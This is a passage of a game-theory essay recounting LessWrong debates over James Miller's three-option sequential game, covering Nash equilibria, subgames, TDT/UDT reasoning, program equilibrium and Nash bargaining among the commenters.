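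In his last comment, Armstrong asked whether JGWeissman also rejected his earlier post, *False vacuum: the universe playing quantum suicide*, which Armstrong called the same problem in reverse. In that post, space is unstable and may collapse at any moment, and the measure of the branch in which life survives falls by a factor of a trillion every second. One reader suggested a simpler version. You are in a locked room with a cake and a vial of deadly gas, and each minute the vial breaks in half of the remaining measure. The cake would taste a little better in ten minutes, but by then you would be alive in only 1/1,024 of the original measure. You would eat now if you counted raw measure, but wait if you counted only the branches where you survive.

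Here the loss is proportional from the start, since each branch loses a share of whatever it has. JGWeissman's argument about a fixed 10M that arrives regardless has no obvious counterpart, so the case would have been a useful test of how widely their objection applied, but they did not reply.

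## Can two rational players beat the equilibrium? The game debated with James Miller

TDT and CDT agree about Armstrong's universe, but they can disagree about a small game that James Miller posted on LessWrong, because each player has to guess how the other will reason. JGWeissman joined that discussion some time after the exchange with Armstrong, gave the classical answer to the game, and then argued that two rational players should be able to do better.

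### Miller's game

Player 1 picks A, B or C. If player 1 picks A, the game ends. Otherwise, player 2 learns only that player 1 did not pick A, and then picks X or Y. In the table, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 picks X | Player 2 picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks A | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 picks B | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 picks C | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |

The players are rational, care only about their own payoffs, play once and can't communicate. Each knows all this, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

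An obvious argument leads player 1 to pick A. Since A pays 3 and B pays only 2, player 1 should never pick B. If player 2 gets to move, player 1 must therefore have picked C, and player 2 should answer with X. Player 1 foresees this and picks A.

Miller thought that this argument was wrong and that the game has no solution. The reasoning that rules out B also rules out C, so if player 2 gets to move, they know that part of the reasoning has failed. They can't conclude that player 1 picked C just because the proof against B took fewer steps. They can't simply call player 1 irrational either, because picking C is a good bet if player 2 is more than 50% likely to pick Y. That likelihood depends on what player 2 would believe on getting to move, which is what's in question.

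One reader objected that, by the same logic, a prisoner's dilemma in which the players take turns would have no solution, because the second player never expects to see cooperation. But that player sees what the first one did, and defecting gives a higher payoff in either case. Miller's player 2 has to guess whether player 1 chose B or C, and the best move depends on that guess.

The game has Nash equilibria, meaning sets of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In all of them, player 1 picks A, so player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 0. Player 2 would pick Y at most half the time. If Y were any likelier, player 1 would always pick C, and player 2 would then want to pick X. Miller's puzzle is what player 2 should believe in a situation that never arises in equilibrium.

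### The dispute over subgames

JGWeissman set A aside and solved the rest. Let b be the probability that player 1 picks B rather than C, and x the probability that player 2 picks X. Neither player will mix two options unless both pay the same on average:

- for player 2, X pays 1 − b and Y pays 2b, so b = 1/3
- for player 1, B pays 2 and C pays 6(1 − x), so x = 2/3

Player 1 can expect only 2 from this part of the game, so A is better.

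Miller objected that this part isn't a subgame, meaning a part of a game that players can analyse on its own. A subgame has to start at a point where the player about to move knows where they are. In reply, JGWeissman drew the game as a tree in which player 1 moves twice. Player 1 first decides whether to pick A. If they don't, they reach a point S, where they choose between B and C. Player 1 knows when they are at S, and both positions that player 2 can't tell apart come after it, so the part starting at S is a subgame.

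Each was right about a different tree. In the game as Miller described it, player 1 chooses among all three options at once, so the only subgame is the whole game. Splitting that choice in two creates the point S but doesn't change the players' options, information or payoffs. Rational play shouldn't depend on which tree someone draws, so the definition can't settle the argument.

Miller's more important objection was that player 2 can't ignore the fact that player 1 turned down A. Someone who gave up the certain 3 from A is unlikely to have done it for the 2 that B gives, so turning down A seems to be evidence for C. This partly conflicts with Miller's own post, where he denies that player 2 can assume C, although evidence for C is weaker than proof.

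JGWeissman answered that player 1 would include some chance of B to make C more valuable, not for B's own payoff, because the chance of B gives player 2 a reason to pick Y. Miller replied that player 2 observes only player 1's choice, not the probabilities behind it.

This dispute repeats the disagreement over Newcomb's problem. If player 1's odds can affect player 2 only through what player 2 sees, Miller is right and including B achieves nothing. JGWeissman's answer works if player 2 can predict the odds by modelling how player 1 decides, as Omega does. That assumption is reasonable in an argument about TDT, but JGWeissman was using it to defend the classical answer.

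There is a better defence of the classical answer. Suppose that player 1 intends to pick A but occasionally slips, and that slips are much rarer when they lose player 1 more. If player 2 would pick Y more than a third of the time, player 1 loses less by slipping to C than to B, so player 2 should expect C and switch to X. If player 2 would pick Y less than a third of the time, player 1 loses less by slipping to B, so player 2 should expect B and switch to Y. Only JGWeissman's probabilities are stable. One reader identified them as the game's only "proper equilibrium" and wrote that JGWeissman had the right idea but the wrong terminology. The reader later decided that this kind of equilibrium didn't make sense for the game.

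Other assumptions about slips lead to other answers. If slips to B and C are equally likely, player 2 should pick Y, but then player 1 would pick C on purpose and pass it off as a slip. Miller had chosen the payoffs to produce this difficulty. Emile, a reader, supposed that player 1 picks each option with at least some tiny probability t. In this solution, which Miller called a great answer, player 1 picks B with probability t and C with probability 2t, while player 2 picks Y half the time. Because player 1 now picks C partly on purpose, C has to be worth as much as A, so player 2 picks Y more often than in JGWeissman's version. As t shrinks towards zero, player 1 picks A almost every time, and the payoffs return to 3 and 0.

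JGWeissman also offered an argument for A that didn't depend on what player 2 learns. If the information helps player 1, player 2 should ignore it, and if it helps player 2, player 1 has even more reason to pick A. But this assumes that whatever helps one player hurts the other, and some outcomes in this game are better for both, as JGWeissman had pointed out at the start of the exchange.

### Outcomes that are better for both

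JGWeissman wrote that the classical solution allows Pareto improvements, which make at least one player better off and none worse off. In their example, player 1 always picks C, and player 2 picks Y two-thirds of the time. Player 1's expected payoff is then 4, and player 2's is 1/3.

Yudkowsky suggested that player 1 toss a fair coin between B and C and that player 2 pick Y, which gives player 1 the same 4 but raises player 2's payoff to 1. Another commenter, itaibn0, suggested playing B 70% of the time and C 30%. In general, if player 1 picks C with probability c and B otherwise, and player 2 picks Y, the payoffs are 2 + 4c and 2 − 2c. Both players do better than in equilibrium when c is between 1/4 and 1. Within this range, one player can gain only if the other loses.

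| Proposal | Player 1's strategy | Player 2's strategy | Expected payoffs | Who is tempted to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JGWeissman's example | C | 1/3 X, 2/3 Y | 4 and 1/3 | Player 2, to X |
| Yudkowsky's | 1/2 B, 1/2 C | Y | 4 and 1 | Player 1, to C |
| itaibn0's | 7/10 B, 3/10 C | Y | 3.2 and 1.4 | Player 1, to C |

None of these is a Nash equilibrium. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a player 1 who counts on Y can get 6 instead of 4 by always picking C. A player 2 who foresees this will pick X, and then player 1 is better off with A. Yudkowsky accepted that his proposal wasn't a Nash equilibrium but thought it could be a "timeless" one. He added that player 2 has an unusual reason to trust player 1, since a player 1 who expected classical play would have picked A.

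### The link that TDT would need

When JGWeissman asked what two TDT or UDT players would do in this game, Miller was unsure. According to Yudkowsky, two TDT players would both cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, at least if they run the same computation. Miller's players, unlike those in the prisoner's dilemma, have different options and payoffs, so the shared computation would have to output a plan for both roles, such as "as player 1, toss a coin between B and C; as player 2, pick Y".

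Each player would also have to expect that abandoning their part of the plan would change what the other does. Yudkowsky's proposal requires player 2 to be able to predict player 1's odds, but that isn't enough. A player 2 who predicts the odds and then picks the better reply will choose Y as long as c is below 2/3. Player 1 could therefore raise c to just under 2/3 and get almost 4.67, leaving player 2 with slightly more than 0.67. Several readers proposed this as the solution. To hold player 1 to a fair coin, player 2 must be disposed to pick X if c is any higher than 1/2, even when Y would give a higher payoff.

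In JGWeissman's example, player 1 must predict player 2's choice. Once player 1 has picked C, player 2 gets more from X than from Y, just as the hitchhiker does better by not paying after reaching town. But if player 1 can foresee that player 2 would pick X, player 1 picks A and player 2 gets nothing. JGWeissman wrote that player 2 should want to "logically" cause player 1 not to have chosen A, and acknowledged that this goes beyond classical game theory. UDT gives player 2 a clear reason to pick Y often enough, because an updateless player chooses a policy without assuming that player 1 has already passed up A.

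One reader replaced the players with computer programs. If player 1's program receives no input and player 2's program is told only whether player 1's program picked A, every equilibrium still gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 0. If each program can also read the other's source code, better outcomes can be stable. For example, player 2's program could pick Y only if player 1's program tosses a fair coin between B and C, and X otherwise. Player 1's program could toss that coin only if player 2's program follows this rule, and pick A otherwise. Player 1 would then get at most 3 instead of 4 by submitting a program that does anything else, and player 2 would get 0 instead of 1.

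This is an instance of a general result. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* (Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman, 2010) shows that in two-player games where players can observe each other's strategies with certainty, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what they could secure alone. In Miller's game, player 1 can secure 3 and player 2 only 0, so all the proposals in the table qualify.

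Real programs may not have the computing power to analyse each other thoroughly. Simple checks of the other program's text can still be better than nothing, according to a discussion of a programming tournament in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). Miller's players can't read any code. They know that the other player is rational, but this links their decisions only if being rational already means reasoning in the same way about both roles. UDT agents are supposed to cooperate through a "handshake", but *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* reports that models of this cover only special cases or rely on unrealistic assumptions.

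### Choosing among the improvements

Even if the players can trust each other, they still have to settle on the same outcome. Yudkowsky's choice seemed arbitrary to itaibn0, who asked why player 1 shouldn't pick C and player 2 pick Y, which gives the highest total, 6. Someone who had to commit to a plan before knowing which player they were would choose that.

JGWeissman objected that the total depends on the units. Multiplying all of player 2's utilities by 100 describes the same preferences, but the highest total then comes from B and Y, at 2 + 200 = 202, while C and Y still add up to 6. The equilibrium doesn't depend on the units. As Tewolde and Conitzer note, multiplying a player's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes neither the best responses nor the Nash equilibria.

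itaibn0 agreed and explained that they had offered the total only as a comparison; the only choice they endorsed was A. They then asked how anyone could know that Yudkowsky's proposal would survive the same change of units. They had the same doubt about their own 70% and 30%, since 5/7 and 2/7 would have worked equally well.

JGWeissman replied that Yudkowsky's strategy at least gives both players more than the equilibrium does. This is true whatever units the payoffs are measured in, because it compares each player's payoff only with what that same player would get at equilibrium. But many strategies give both players more than the equilibrium. JGWeissman admitted that it wasn't clear which of these ideally rational players would choose, or how, and maintained only that they should choose one of them.

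Joshua Blaine, another commenter, suggested that the players might gain equally over the classical result, but didn't work out where the gains would be equal. They are equal under Yudkowsky's coin toss, which gives each player exactly 1 more than the equilibrium. If equal gains are the reason for the coin toss, this also answers itaibn0's question. If player 2's utilities were multiplied by 100, player 1 would have to pick C about 98.5% of the time to keep the gains equal.

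Tyrrell McAllister defended adding utilities with an argument he described as tongue-in-cheek. He argued that if both players follow Rationality and nothing else, Rationality must have a utility function, and the only candidate is a weighted sum of the players' utilities. When JGWeissman objected that a change of units would change the answer, McAllister replied that the weights would compensate. Dividing player 2's weight by 100 does cancel the effect of multiplying that player's utilities by 100, but the game gives no basis for choosing the original weights.

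A weighted sum also can't single out any of the mixtures. If player 2's weight is less than twice player 1's, the sum is highest at C and Y, where player 2 gains nothing. If it is more than twice, the sum is highest at B and Y, where player 1 gets 2 and would have done better with A. If it is exactly twice, all the mixtures tie.

The Nash bargaining solution avoids the problem with units by maximising the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Here that product, (4c − 1)(2 − 2c), is highest at c = 5/8, which gives the players 4.5 and 0.75. Multiplying player 2's utilities by 100 multiplies every product by 100, so the best c stays the same. One reader suspected that UDT players would always reach this solution but had no proof. The solution meets JGWeissman's objection better than a sum does, but each player would still need a reason to expect the other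 to use it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, study a different approach, in which players send representatives to play for them. By default, each player would tell their representative to play the original game as well as possible. The players can instead agree to restrict the representatives' strategies and change the utilities they pursue, in search of instructions that safely improve on this default. But they have to coordinate on those instructions beforehand, and Miller's players can't do that because they can't communicate.
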